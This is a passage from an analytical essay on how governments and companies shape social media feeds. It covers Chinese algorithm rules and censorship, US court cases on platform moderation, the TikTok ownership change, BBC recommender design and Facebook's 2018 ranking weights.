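The China scholar Perry Link described a similar effect on writers in *The Anaconda in the Chandelier* (2002). If people don't know what will provoke the authorities, they avoid much more than they would under a clear rule. For *China's Censorship 2.0* (2009), Rebecca MacKinnon tested politically sensitive posts on 15 Chinese blogging services and found that the services differed widely in what they deleted, as one would expect if each company was making its own guess. Both works predate the Provisions,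 which use the same kind of open-ended language.

Penalties don't always make it clearer what platforms may show. In June 2020, the regulator ordered Weibo to freeze its popular topics list for a week for having "disturbed online order". *Web Regulator Slams Weibo for 'Disturbing Online Order'* (Mowbray, 2020) reports that the regulator didn't give specific details. Sixth Tone (2020) adds that Weibo was also fined an unspecified amount, and that the regulator linked the case to a person surnamed Jiang without further explanation. Another platform couldn't tell from the penalty whether Weibo had shown too much about the case or too little.

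The regulator acted against five platforms in September 2025. It first criticised Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app similar to Instagram, for letting celebrity trivia and other "negative content" fill its trending list. SpaceDaily reports that the regulator didn't describe the punishments. Weibo and Kuaishou were next, and *Platforms punished for lack of oversight* (Luo and Li, 2025) reports that their penalties included warnings, a deadline for corrections and action against the people responsible. The regulator then acted against Toutiao and UC Browser, partly for amplifying gossip and extreme incidents (Caixin Global, 2025). "Negative content" could mean a video of self-harm or a complaint about rents, so a cautious company has reason to keep both off its trending list.

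A creator can tell whether a scene is staged much more easily than whether it has enough positive energy, so rules on labeling staged material are easier to follow. In May 2026, the regulator announced penalties for more than 98,000 accounts that had failed to name their sources or to label staged or AI-generated material. ECNS's *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (2026) mentions AI-generated videos of dogs cooking and staged scenes of delivery drivers facing discrimination.

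However, enforcement also protects officials from ridicule. Zheng (2026) reports in *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies* that the police punished two users for mocking a village official over "gold" earrings at about the time new rules for content creators came out.

Zhuang Rongwen, the regulator's head, claims that more than 60 operations between 2021 and 2025 removed 828 million items and led to action against 170 million accounts, in an article translated in *2026: PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (Cowhig, 2026). That is about 450,000 items a day. Zhuang's totals combine illegal material with merely undesirable material, so it is impossible to tell from them how much was fraud or pornography and how much was political criticism.

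### The government's case

The government also presents its rules as protection against companies. Article 8 forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Other articles require platforms to keep harmful recommendations away from minors, help protect older people from fraud, and improve the software that determines workers' pay and hours. Article 21 prohibits unreasonable price differences based on customers' habits. The regulator has also targeted echo chambers (Fortune, 2024).

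Regulators have used these powers against large companies. In January 2026, they issued a trial list of prohibited algorithm practices for services such as food delivery and ride-hailing. Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* reports that major companies then made 63 changes. Several promised not to assign orders according to a worker's age or gender, and authorities said that platforms had largely stopped fining riders for late deliveries. Xinhua is a state news agency, and the number of changes doesn't show how much riders' work improved. The regulator also admitted that some companies were making only selective corrections or waiting for their competitors to act. The waiting is a good argument for state action, because no company has to go first when a rule binds them all.

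Users also help apply the rules. On Douyin, about 5.96 million people serve as community reviewers (Caixin Global, 2025). After an identity check and a test on the platform's policies, they judge whether the platform should recommend each of 20 short videos a day. Many of the videos are borderline. The reviewers influence what others see, but reviewing doesn't give them a vote on which values the state promotes.

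Minors, workers and older people could have all these protections without Articles 6 and 11. A government can ban addictive design without requiring patriotic content on the front page, so consumer protection does little to justify the duty to promote approved values.

### Government content on Douyin

Lu and Pan measured how much official content reached Douyin's Trending page before the Provisions took effect. They recorded the page's topics every hour from 18 March to 17 June 2020 and later collected the accompanying videos, 50,813 in all on 9,946 topics. Four native Chinese speakers sorted the accounts by type and the topics by subject. The main analysis leaves out videos about Covid-19, because the pandemic had produced an unusual amount of official content.

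Accounts belonging to the government, the party or state media produced 42.5 per cent of the trending videos. Ordinary users produced 30.8 per cent, celebrities 14.7 per cent and unofficial media 12.0 per cent. Most of the official videos came from broadcasters, newspapers and other state media. The government's and party's own accounts made only about 13 per cent of these, an estimate based on multiplying the number of accounts of each type by their average number of videos.

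Only 33.7 per cent of the official videos were propaganda, even though Lu and Pan defined it broadly enough to include road closure announcements. Another 30.0 per cent were human interest stories, and 8.1 per cent were positive-energy stories. Official accounts posted 42.5 per cent of all the trending videos, so their propaganda made up about 14 per cent of the total. The official videos were also bright and very short, features that earlier research had linked to attracting attention.

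Lu and Pan checked whether there was little propaganda because users preferred other videos. They looked at topics that only official accounts had covered, assuming the state was more likely to have placed these on the list. On these topics, propaganda rose, but only to 49.8 per cent of the videos from government and party accounts. Lu and Pan suggest that the lighter material may attract an audience for propaganda or distract people from unwelcome topics. It could also make official accounts seem less authoritative.

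The study measured which videos were on the page but not how they got there. State media own most of China's newspapers and broadcasters, so they would probably have a large share of trending news even if the ranking were based only on popularity. Lu and Pan do give examples of cooperation with the government, such as a 2018 topic praising the police and army that Douyin promoted with the Ministry of Public Security. They did not measure whether the videos changed anyone's views.

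A later study, *Decentralized Propaganda in the Era of Digital Media* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2025), collected more than five million videos from over 18,000 official accounts on Douyin. When videos from central accounts matched local ones, local accounts had posted 55 per cent of them first, according to *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, so propaganda didn't simply flow down from Beijing. Local videos were more often about everyday good conduct than about ideology, and they received more likes, shares and comments.

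### Whether the control is totalitarian

A democracy that promotes vaccination doesn't meet the definition of totalitarian control, because it doesn't claim authority over all public values, and independent courts, newspapers and opposition parties can contest its decisions. *An Authoritarian Regime* (1964), by the political scientist Juan Linz, draws a related distinction between authoritarian governments, which allow limited pluralism and lack an elaborate guiding ideology, and totalitarian ones, which use an ideology to direct all of society.

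China has no independent body that can overrule the state's choice of values. Complaints under the Provisions go to the agencies that enforce them. Companies can sue government agencies, but the courts are under the party's leadership. Zhuang, who signed the Provisions as head of the internet regulator, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department.

Researchers disagree more about whether the state claims authority over all public values. The political scientist Andrew Nathan argued in *Authoritarian Resilience* (2003) that China had moved from totalitarianism to a classic authoritarian regime. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that censors allowed much criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead people to act together. Other researchers have argued that the government lets some sensitive information circulate so that it can deal with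 complaints. Most of the official videos on Douyin weren't about politics.

The economist Chenggang Xu takes the opposite view in *Institutional Genes* (2025). He calls China's system totalitarian and argues that the party can leave much administration to regional governments without giving up control of them. On this view, local officials who make their own videos for the party are doing delegated work rather than exercising independent power.

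The definition concerns who has authority, so it doesn't require the state to dictate every post. Articles 6 and 11 leave no subject on which platforms may choose their own values, and in 2025 the regulator punished companies for something as minor as celebrity gossip. The state may tolerate criticism one day and forbid it the next, and nobody can overrule it. By this definition, China's control of feeds is totalitarian, though its control over what people think is far less complete. Its control of feeds is also a clear case of what Rawls considered oppressive, using state power to unite a society around one doctrine.

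### Mistakes and bad news

Chinese users can't vote out the officials who set the values, and someone who leaves Weibo for Douyin is still subject to the same rules. If the officials are wrong, they have to notice the mistake themselves or let other people point it out.

In 2020, the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published an investigation into how delivery software pushed riders to take dangerous risks. It caused a public outcry, and the Provisions later included protections for such workers. But the article criticised companies, not the party, and officials let it spread. Even criticising companies may be getting riskier. A notice translated in Sinocism's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* announces a two-month campaign in 2026 against "malicious hyping" of information about businesses.

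China Digital Times' *CDT's “404 Deleted Content Archive” Summary for December 2025, Part One* (2026) gives examples of bad news that disappeared from Chinese platforms, including complaints about a steep rise in rural health insurance premiums and discussion of whether museum staff in Nanjing had secretly sold works from the collection. Other deleted posts were about an advertisement by the delivery company Meituan that glossed over the hardships of its riders. These posts were disappearing while the government was making rules to protect riders. The archive gained 41 articles that month, only a small fraction of what disappears, so it can't be used to estimate how common each kind of deletion is. Posts that platforms quietly demote are even harder to count.

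In September 2025, the regulator also began a two-month campaign against "malicious" content, including expressions of world-weariness, according to The Standard's *China says combating malicious content in two month social media crackdown*. Some of these posts may encourage self-harm, but others may be the only way other people learn that many young workers see no point in trying harder.

Suppressing bad news can lead to deaths. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness. He died of Covid-19 in February, and the police withdrew the reprimand in March. Citizens who don't know about a problem can't protect themselves or press for action, even if officials learn about it from private reports or from posts they read before platforms delete them.

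### Preferences formed under censorship

A government might point out that most people seem content with the feeds they have. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested whether students in Beijing wanted the news they were missing. China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, but people can get around it with tools such as virtual private networks. In November 2015, Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two universities. They excluded the 331 who already used such tools from the random assignment and divided the other 1,476 as follows.

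| Students | Free access for 18 months | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|
| 185 | No | No |
| 328 | No | Yes |
| 313 | Yes | No |
| 650 | Yes | Yes |

The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters about blocked foreign news sites. For the next two, they could take four quizzes and earn $2.50 for each correct answer. They could find the answers on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Some students received the encouragement without access, to test whether the messages alone changed their views.

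Free access made little difference by itself. Only 55 per cent of the students who received the tool without encouragement activated it. By comparison, 86 per cent of those who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service at the same time activated their subscription within a week. Fewer than 5 per cent of the tool's active users regularly read foreign news. The newsletters didn't change this much, but the quizzes did. During the quiz period, active users who had received both access and encouragement spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site. Since small rewards were enough to get students to read foreign news, Chen and Yang doubt that fear of punishment was the main reason the others stayed away.

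The encouraged students kept reading the site after the rewards stopped. On average, they spent 3.4 minutes a week more on it than students given access alone, counting those who never activated the tool as zero. During the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, they spent about 9 minutes on it and the others about 2, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019). When the free access ended, about 23 per cent of the encouraged group paid to keep it.

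SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that students newly exposed to uncensored news trusted the Chinese government 21.3 per cent less than those who weren't. They were also 64 per cent more likely to plan to attend graduate school abroad, but they didn't become more likely to protest.

This is better evidence of adaptive preferences than a survey, because the students' choices changed after they tried the alternative. It doesn't prove that censorship caused all of their initial indifference. Students in an uncensored country might also ignore a foreign newspaper until someone paid them to read it, and the experiment had no such comparison group. The participants were mostly from an elite university, and 24.1 per cent of the original sample dropped out by the final survey. The experiment also tested access to websites,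 not a change in feed ranking. Even so, the students' initial lack of interest was a poor guide to what they would value after they tried it, so a government can't justify its choice of values by saying that few people ask for anything else.

The information didn't spread far by itself. If a student who read foreign news knew about a censored event, their roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang used this result in a simple model of the student population and concluded that censorship could survive even if many more students had free access. If every student also received encouragement, enough would seek out censored news to inform the whole student population.

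## Democratic governments: American speech law, the TikTok sale and the BBC

Elected governments also try to influence feeds, but companies can challenge them in independent courts, which companies in China can't do. In the United States, Texas and Florida tried to force platforms to treat political views equally, federal officials privately pressed platforms about posts, and Congress ordered a Chinese company to sell TikTok. In Britain, the BBC, a public broadcaster, runs its own recommender systems under duties set by royal charter.

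### Compelled balance in Texas and Florida

Texas and Florida passed their laws in 2021, when many Republicans believed that platforms were silencing conservatives. The Texas law prohibits platforms with more than 50 million monthly users from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, with some exceptions. Florida's law, among other things, bars large platforms from demoting posts by or about political candidates. Both laws also require platforms that remove a post to tell the user why.

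Under the Texas law, a platform could still act against a whole subject. Suppose a false post about a vaccine has a ranking score of 0.40 and an accurate one has a score of 0.30. Halving the false post's score would put the accurate one first, 0.30 to 0.20, but the platform would be acting on viewpoint. Halving the scores of all posts about vaccines would comply with the law, but the false post would stay ahead, 0.20 to 0.15. Ranking by predicted likes and replies would probably have remained legal too, because it doesn't single out a viewpoint. The law would therefore have shifted influence over the order of posts from the company's judgement to users' reactions.

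NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, and another industry group challenged both laws. The two federal appeals courts that heard the cases disagreed with each other. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, thought the state had no legitimate interest in tilting public debate. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held that a platform's decisions about which posts to show aren't speech at all.

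In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously set aside both decisions and sent the cases back, without ruling on whether either law was constitutional. NetChoice had brought a "facial" challenge, which attacks a law as a whole, so it had to show that each law's unconstitutional uses were substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The lower courts had considered little besides Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, although the laws might also cover direct messages, Gmail's filters or customer reviews on Etsy.

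### Why the majority treated a feed as speech

Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion then explained why the Texas law would probably fail if the state applied it to the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. She relied on earlier cases in which a government had made someone carry other people's messages. In 1974, the Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticised. In 1995, it held that Massachusetts couldn't make the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade admit a gay and lesbian group. Choosing what went into the newspaper or the parade was a form of expression, even though other people supplied the material.

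The government had won some similar cases. A shopping centre in California had to let people hand out leaflets, and law schools had to let military recruiters on to their campuses. But the shopping centre's owner and the law schools weren't expressing anything by hosting visitors. Kagan thought Facebook and YouTube were more like the newspaper, because they write rules about which messages deserve less attention and design their software to follow them. It didn't matter that they accept nearly everything users post, because the parade's organisers had also accepted almost everyone.

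Texas argued that it wanted a better balance of views. Kagan replied that "it is no job for government to decide what counts as the right balance". Even under a fairly lenient test, a law that restricts expression needs a substantial purpose unrelated to suppressing it, and Texas's purpose was to change what the feeds expressed. This was hard to deny, because the governor had said when he signed the law that the companies were part of a dangerous movement to silence conservatives.

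Texans can vote out the legislators who passed the law, but elections don't protect people well from a majority that favours its own side. A party that wins votes by promising to stop "censorship" of its supporters may win more by keeping that promise. The courts protected people better here because they can block a law even when most voters like it.

### What the ruling left open

The majority said it wasn't dealing with feeds whose software responds "solely to how users act online", without any separate standards for content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote that the constitutional analysis might differ for these feeds. She also asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and lets the system decide what counts as hateful.

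This could matter a great deal, because companies often defend engagement ranking by saying it gives people what they want. X, for instance, claims to rely on what its model learns from users. Insisting that users decide makes it harder for a company to argue that its feed expresses its own views. However, somebody at X still chose the weights for likes and replies. If a court treated those weights as the company's editorial judgement, very few feeds would count as driven only by user behaviour.

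McBrien (2024) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* that the Court signalled protection only for ranking that enforces a platform's content rules, and that companies will have to justify other claims to protection. On this reading, a legislature might be able to restrict addictive ranking but not a platform's rule against hate speech.

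Some conservatives think the ruling leaves companies with too much power. Fitzhenry (2024), in *Supreme Court Gives Ominous Forecast for State Laws Regulating Social Media*, complains that "the modern public square is private." If Facebook unfairly demoted one party's candidates before an election, those candidates could not vote out its owner. Kagan acknowledged that a few private companies may have great influence over opinion, but thought it more dangerous to let the government correct the mix of views. A state law can impose one party's idea of balance on every large platform at once. Kagan also left governments other ways to limit the companies' power, such as competition law, which could give users more platforms to choose from without letting the government decide what any of them shows.

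Later rulings have mostly been about procedure. In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit returned the Texas case to the trial court to establish which activities the law covers, according to Law360's *5th Circuit Remands For Lower Court Review Of Social Media Moderation Law* (2024). In *Rebuked by the Supreme Court, Fifth Circuit Now Is Making Life Rough* (2024), First Amendment scholar Clay Calvert cites this case as a warning that a Supreme Court victory can lead to a longer and harder fight for the winner. NetChoice's win in *Moody* also made its next case harder. In April 2025, the Fifth Circuit (2025) lifted an injunction against a Mississippi law because the trial court hadn't done the detailed analysis that *Moody* requires.

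Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another In Social Media Law* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the same court upheld an injunction against a Texas requirement that online services monitor and filter what minors can see. The court based its decision on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that limits platforms' liability for what their users post. Texas Policy Research's *Fifth Circuit Blocks Key SCOPE Act Provision* explains that the court therefore didn't decide the free speech questions. Platforms can use both Section 230 and the First Amendment as defences against state laws on feeds, and Congress could remove only the Section 230 defence by passing a new law.

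### Pressure behind the scenes

Officials can also influence a feed by contacting the company privately. During the Covid-19 pandemic, staff at the White House and several federal agencies urged platforms to act against posts they considered false or dangerous. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued, claiming this pressure amounted to censorship. A federal judge restricted such contacts in 2023, and the Fifth Circuit narrowed his order.

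In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court voted six to three to throw out the order because none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring the case. To get an order about future conduct, they had to show that a platform was likely to restrict their own posts because of something officials did. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, pointed out that platforms had their own reasons for limiting such posts and had begun doing so before many of their contacts with officials. The majority didn't decide whether the officials' pressure was lawful. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought that at least one user had standing and that officials had probably broken the law by pressing Facebook.

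A connection would be hard to prove in most cases like this. Suppose a platform demotes 100 posts a month under its own rule against false medical claims. Officials complain, and the next month it demotes 120. Even if the complaint caused the whole increase, it would explain only 20 of the 120 demotions, and none of the 120 authors could tell from these figures whether their post was among the 20.

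A month before *Murthy*, the Court held unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* that a regulator may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing views on the government's behalf. Officials can still legally try to persuade companies, sometimes for good reason, such as to warn a platform about a foreign influence campaign. But a polite request may sound like a threat if it comes from someone who can investigate the company.

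Both parties have used such requests. In October 2025, President Trump's attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced that Facebook had removed a group about immigration agents in Chicago after her department contacted the company. She said people were using the group to target agents. Voters can remove a president who abuses this influence, but only if they find out about it. They learned about the Chicago request because Bondi chose to publicise it. A rule requiring officials to publish their requests, with delays when a police investigation needed them, would give voters and courts more information.

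### TikTok's change of owner

In April 2024, Congress passed a law that required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. Legislators feared that China's government could collect Americans' data or secretly influence what they watched. The law also prohibited any continuing "operational relationship" between ByteDance and the new owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm.

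TikTok argued that the law violated its freedom of speech. In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided in January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously because of the risk to users' data. The justices concluded that Congress would have passed it for that reason alone, so they didn't have to decide whether the fear of manipulated feeds was enough to justify it. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with leaving that question open, because people may disagree about whether a platform's choices are covert manipulation or editorial discretion.

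The deadline was 19 January 2025, and the app briefly went offline. President Trump took office the next day and repeatedly delayed enforcement while his administration looked for a buyer. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat who had opposed the law, calls these delays illegal in a letter to the new company (Markey, 2026).

On 22 January 2026, the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over. According to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, its three managing investors, which own 15 per cent each, are the private equity firm Silver Lake, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent. A memo reported by Fortune (2025) put the share held by affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors at 30.1 per cent. On those figures, ByteDance and its existing investors together own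 half of the venture, although many of those investors are American.

The founding announcement divides control of the service as follows.

| Part of the service | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Content moderation and safety rules in the US | The joint venture |
| Retraining, testing and updating the recommendation algorithm on US data | The joint venture |
| Storing the algorithm and US data, and helping to check the code | Oracle |
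| Advertising, marketing, e-commerce and links with TikTok abroad | TikTok's global business |

ByteDance still owns the underlying algorithm and licenses it to the venture. Markey argues that Congress tried to end this sort of relationship, but the law lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump approved this one. *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that the licence might prevent the venture from removing controls that ByteDance built to satisfy China's government. It calls for the venture to publish the licence and let independent researchers test the feed. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* adds that Oracle can audit the algorithm but can't change it alone.

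Checking the code may not reveal much. Markey cites a Justice Department official's estimate that TikTok's software has two billion lines of code, which Oracle thought would take three years to review. ByteDance could send updates during the review. A small change that favours one kind of video could also look like an ordinary commercial decision.

"Retraining" is similarly vague. The software could learn from American users to predict more accurately who will finish or share a video, while keeping the same weight for each. The feed would then still reflect the same values. In May 2026, Markey asked the venture which systems it would retrain, on what data and when, and complained that it had disclosed little in its first four months.

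The sale also created a new risk of political influence. Oracle's co-founder and chairman, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump. NewsOne's *Understanding TikTok's New Ownership* quotes Sarah Bauerle-Danzman, who studies national security and investment, asking "whether we're trading one form of undue state influence for another". Trump said the app would belong to "great American patriots" and be "an important voice", as Nkhwashu (2026) reports in *TikTok launches new entity to avert US ban*. Under *Moody*, a president couldn't order TikTok to favour his supporters. But if he helps choose an owner who does so willingly, the owner can claim the ranking is its own protected speech.

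The venture's board appointed its chief executive, Adam Presser, so he presumably answers to the board and its investors. Users have no say in his appointment. Voters can replace the president, but that wouldn't automatically change TikTok's owners. Congress could have reduced the risk of favouritism by having an independent body approve the buyer, or by requiring the government to publish the terms of the sale.

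### What has changed on TikTok since the sale

Within days of the takeover, users claimed that TikTok was hiding videos critical of Trump and of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose agents were carrying out raids in Minneapolis. Others couldn't send the name "Epstein" in private messages. One creator showed PBS how his video about a fatal shooting by an ICE agent had become a blank square for some viewers. According to Reason (2026), California state senator Scott Wiener called TikTok "state-controlled media", while the company blamed a power cut at a data centre.

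Eight academics checked these claims in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* by tracking public videos with particular keywords. They compared political terms, including "ICE", "Trump" and "Epstein", with "recipe" and "Oscar". Posts about all these topics fell to almost zero on 25 January, the day of the reported outage, and views followed a similar pattern. A politically motivated filter would have had no reason to hide posts about recipes. Mentions of ICE and the Minneapolis shootings recovered about 24 hours after the drop.

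The keyword totals can't rule out censorship of a few posts, or of one side of an argument if the other side gained enough to make up for it. The researchers couldn't see private messages, so they didn't test the claim about "Epstein" there. They warn that false accusations may make censorship more tempting. If people will accuse a company of helping the president whatever it does, it has less to lose by actually helping him.

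In a second study, *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) looked for differences between political sides. They tracked 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour from 3 to 28 April 2026, grouped the accounts by their position on Trump, on immigration enforcement and on Israel and Palestine, and measured views per thousand followers. When they pooled all 556,946 hourly observations, the difference between the sides seemed overwhelming, with a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰ of arising by chance.

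The calculation was misleading because it counted each video again every hour, 99 times for a typical video, as if each count were a separate video. When Ibrahim and Girmay gave each account a single value, the differences disappeared. They could rule out moderate or large differences in reach on Trump and on Israel and Palestine, but not small ones.

Their measure can also make large accounts look suppressed. An account with a million followers and 50,000 views gets 50 views per thousand followers, while one with 10,000 followers and 5,000 views gets 500, despite having a tenth of the views. The side that seemed suppressed had larger accounts, and pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic. Viewers reacted more often, per view, to anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos than to those from the opposing side.

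This is better evidence than users' complaints, but it doesn't settle the matter. The study included too few videos about immigration enforcement, which had caused much of the anger in January, to support a conclusion on that topic. It also began after the sale, so it couldn't show whether the feed had changed. If the new owners had cut the reach of both sides' political videos equally, the comparison would have missed it. Researchers have documented a new owner and a large outage, but they haven't shown that the new owners changed the feed's politics. That will be hard to find out unless TikTok gives researchers more data.

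### How the BBC turns public duties into rankings

A government can also fund a feed with different values without regulating private feeds. The BBC, which reaches more than 90 per cent of British adults every week, uses recommender systems to suggest programmes and articles on services such as iPlayer and BBC News. Its charter requires it to act in the public interest and to "inform, educate and entertain". It must also provide impartial news, support learning and represent the different communities of the United Kingdom.

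None of these duties specifies a ranking weight. A click shows that someone was interested in an article, but not whether it helped them understand the news or whether the overall selection was impartial. The BBC therefore has editors, data scientists and product managers develop each system together. The data scientists first test possible models for accuracy and for how much of the BBC's output they recommend, and then all three groups compare the options. They might reject a model that predicts clicks well but keeps suggesting the same few programmes.

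Editors next choose articles and programmes that are likely to cause trouble, including political, legally sensitive and distressing material, and use them to test a prototype. They score its recommendations and add written comments. A tasteful comedy, for instance, might be a poor suggestion beside a report about a death. The data scientists then adjust the model or add rules that exclude or demote certain items, and the process repeats until the scores are high enough. The system has to meet the quality standard for several weeks in a row before the public sees it.

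The BBC has also tried to stop popular items from crowding out the rest, using a method called inverse propensity scoring, which divides each item's clicks by the chance that a user saw it. Suppose a system shows a drama to all 10,000 users and gets 1,000 clicks, but shows a documentary to only 500 randomly chosen users and gets 100 clicks. The drama's score is 1,000 (1,000 ÷ 1), but the documentary's is 2,000 (100 ÷ 0.05), an estimate of the clicks it would get if everyone saw it.

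The BBC's public values have had less influence on its live recommendation systems than one might expect from its charter. In 2023, it still judged these systems mainly by how often people clicked on recommendations, and it could not tell users why they had received a particular one. Editors' rules could block a harmful combination of items, but the BBC had no established way to measure whether its recommendations left people better informed.

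The method would also be hard to copy on social media. The BBC makes or commissions everything it recommends, so editors have checked the material before software ranks it. They couldn't check the billions of posts on Facebook. But a social platform could use the editors' test list and scoring system to check how its software handles difficult subjects.

### What protects the BBC from ministers

The BBC's duties resemble China's feed rules in that a government decides in broad terms what the public should get from a service. But the charter applies only to the BBC, so people who dislike its idea of impartiality can use other services. The charter also guarantees the BBC's editorial independence. Ministers can't order it to promote a story, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, deals with complaints about its standards.

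The BBC's board appoints the director-general, who runs the organisation, and can dismiss them. Ministers can do neither, but the government selects the board's chair and the four members for the nations of the United Kingdom. The board chooses the other nine of its 14 members, so the government's choices are in a minority, though the chair has more influence than a single vote would give.

In 2023, the BBC's chair, Richard Sharp, resigned after an inquiry found that he had broken the rules on public appointments. Boris Johnson's government had given him the job. When Sharp applied, he hadn't disclosed that he had tried to introduce the head of the civil service to a man who was offering to help Johnson, then prime minister, with his finances. The rules hadn't prevented the appointment, but journalists uncovered the conflict of interest and an independent lawyer investigated it.

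Ministers have more power over the BBC's money. Most of its income comes from a licence fee that households pay to watch live television or iPlayer, and the government sets the amount. In 2022, the government froze the fee for two years while prices were rising quickly. The current charter expires at the end of 2027, and ministers negotiate the next one. A BBC executive who wants a generous settlement may avoid offending ministers without being told to.

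American public broadcasters have less protection than the BBC. In 2025, Congress withdrew $1.1 billion of their funding after Trump accused them of bias. Giving the BBC a longer charter and having an independent body set its licence fee would make it harder for British ministers to apply similar pressure, but would also give voters less control over a service they pay for.

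## Facebook's 2018 change to what its feed rewards

On 11 January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised in a post that the company's main feed, the News Feed, would give people more "meaningful social interactions" with friends and family. He wrote that posts from businesses and the media were crowding out personal moments, according to DW's *Zuckerberg to overhaul Facebook news feed* (2018). Zuckerberg could choose this new value for the feed himself, whereas the BBC gets its values from a royal charter.

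In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Adam Mosseri (2018), then head of the News Feed, explained that the software would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends, such as a friend's request for travel recommendations, and rank those higher. People would see fewer posts from publishers and businesses, and Facebook would keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting.

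Zuckerberg said research showed that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. The company also had a commercial reason, which Hagey and Horwitz reported from internal documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021). Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Both reasons supported the same policy as long as the conversations it encouraged were good for the people having them.

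### How Facebook scored a conversation

The team had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes how they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how much more the authors would post. The weights therefore reflected what kept people posting as well as what they valued. Metz gives these for the first half of 2018:

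| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report the same points except for replies to invitations, which they put at 5 or 30. A comment generally needed at least five different words to be significant, but shorter comments counted too. In *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) report that even a comment of a single full stop was worth 15 likes until 2020.

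With these weights, a post with 100 likes scores 100. A post with 10 likes, 5 angry reactions and 3 long comments scores 10 + 25 + 90 = 125, from only 18 interactions. The comments earn the same points whether they console the author or insult her. Facebook used these points to measure the feed's success, and it ranked posts higher when its software predicted they would earn more points.

Facebook then adjusted the total for how well the poster and the people responding knew each other. It multiplied the points by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. If all the reactions to the second post came from strangers, its score would fall to 37.5. This favored friends' posts, but a big enough quarrel could outweigh the reduction. Even at the rate for strangers, 1,000 long comments would be worth 9,000 points.

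The survey had also given Facebook reasons to be careful, because people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Facebook still counted a reshare at least five times as much as a like. Jenna Burrell, of the research group Data & Society, told Metz that the survey did not appear to ask about the content of the posts or comments.

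### What publishers and political parties did

The change had some good results. Hagey and Horwitz report that people found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and that the fall in comments slowed. More people also used Facebook each day than would have otherwise. But when data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many thought their feeds had got worse.

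That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while his company's videos and articles on self-care and animals struggled. One BuzzFeed list, about things that white people say, had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking the list or arguing about race. Peretti had a financial interest in changing the ranking, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year. But Facebook's researchers checked his complaint and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. They found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and websites.

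Political parties reported a similar incentive. In April 2019, Facebook researchers returning from Europe reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but used what worked. Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

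The parties' accounts are good evidence of how campaigners understood the incentive but weaker evidence of its size, because parties have reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks and the Polish figures are one team's estimate. In the United States, shares of local Republican parties' posts grew to double those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that the researchers who found this thought the ranking change was a possible cause but couldn't confirm it without seeing the algorithm.

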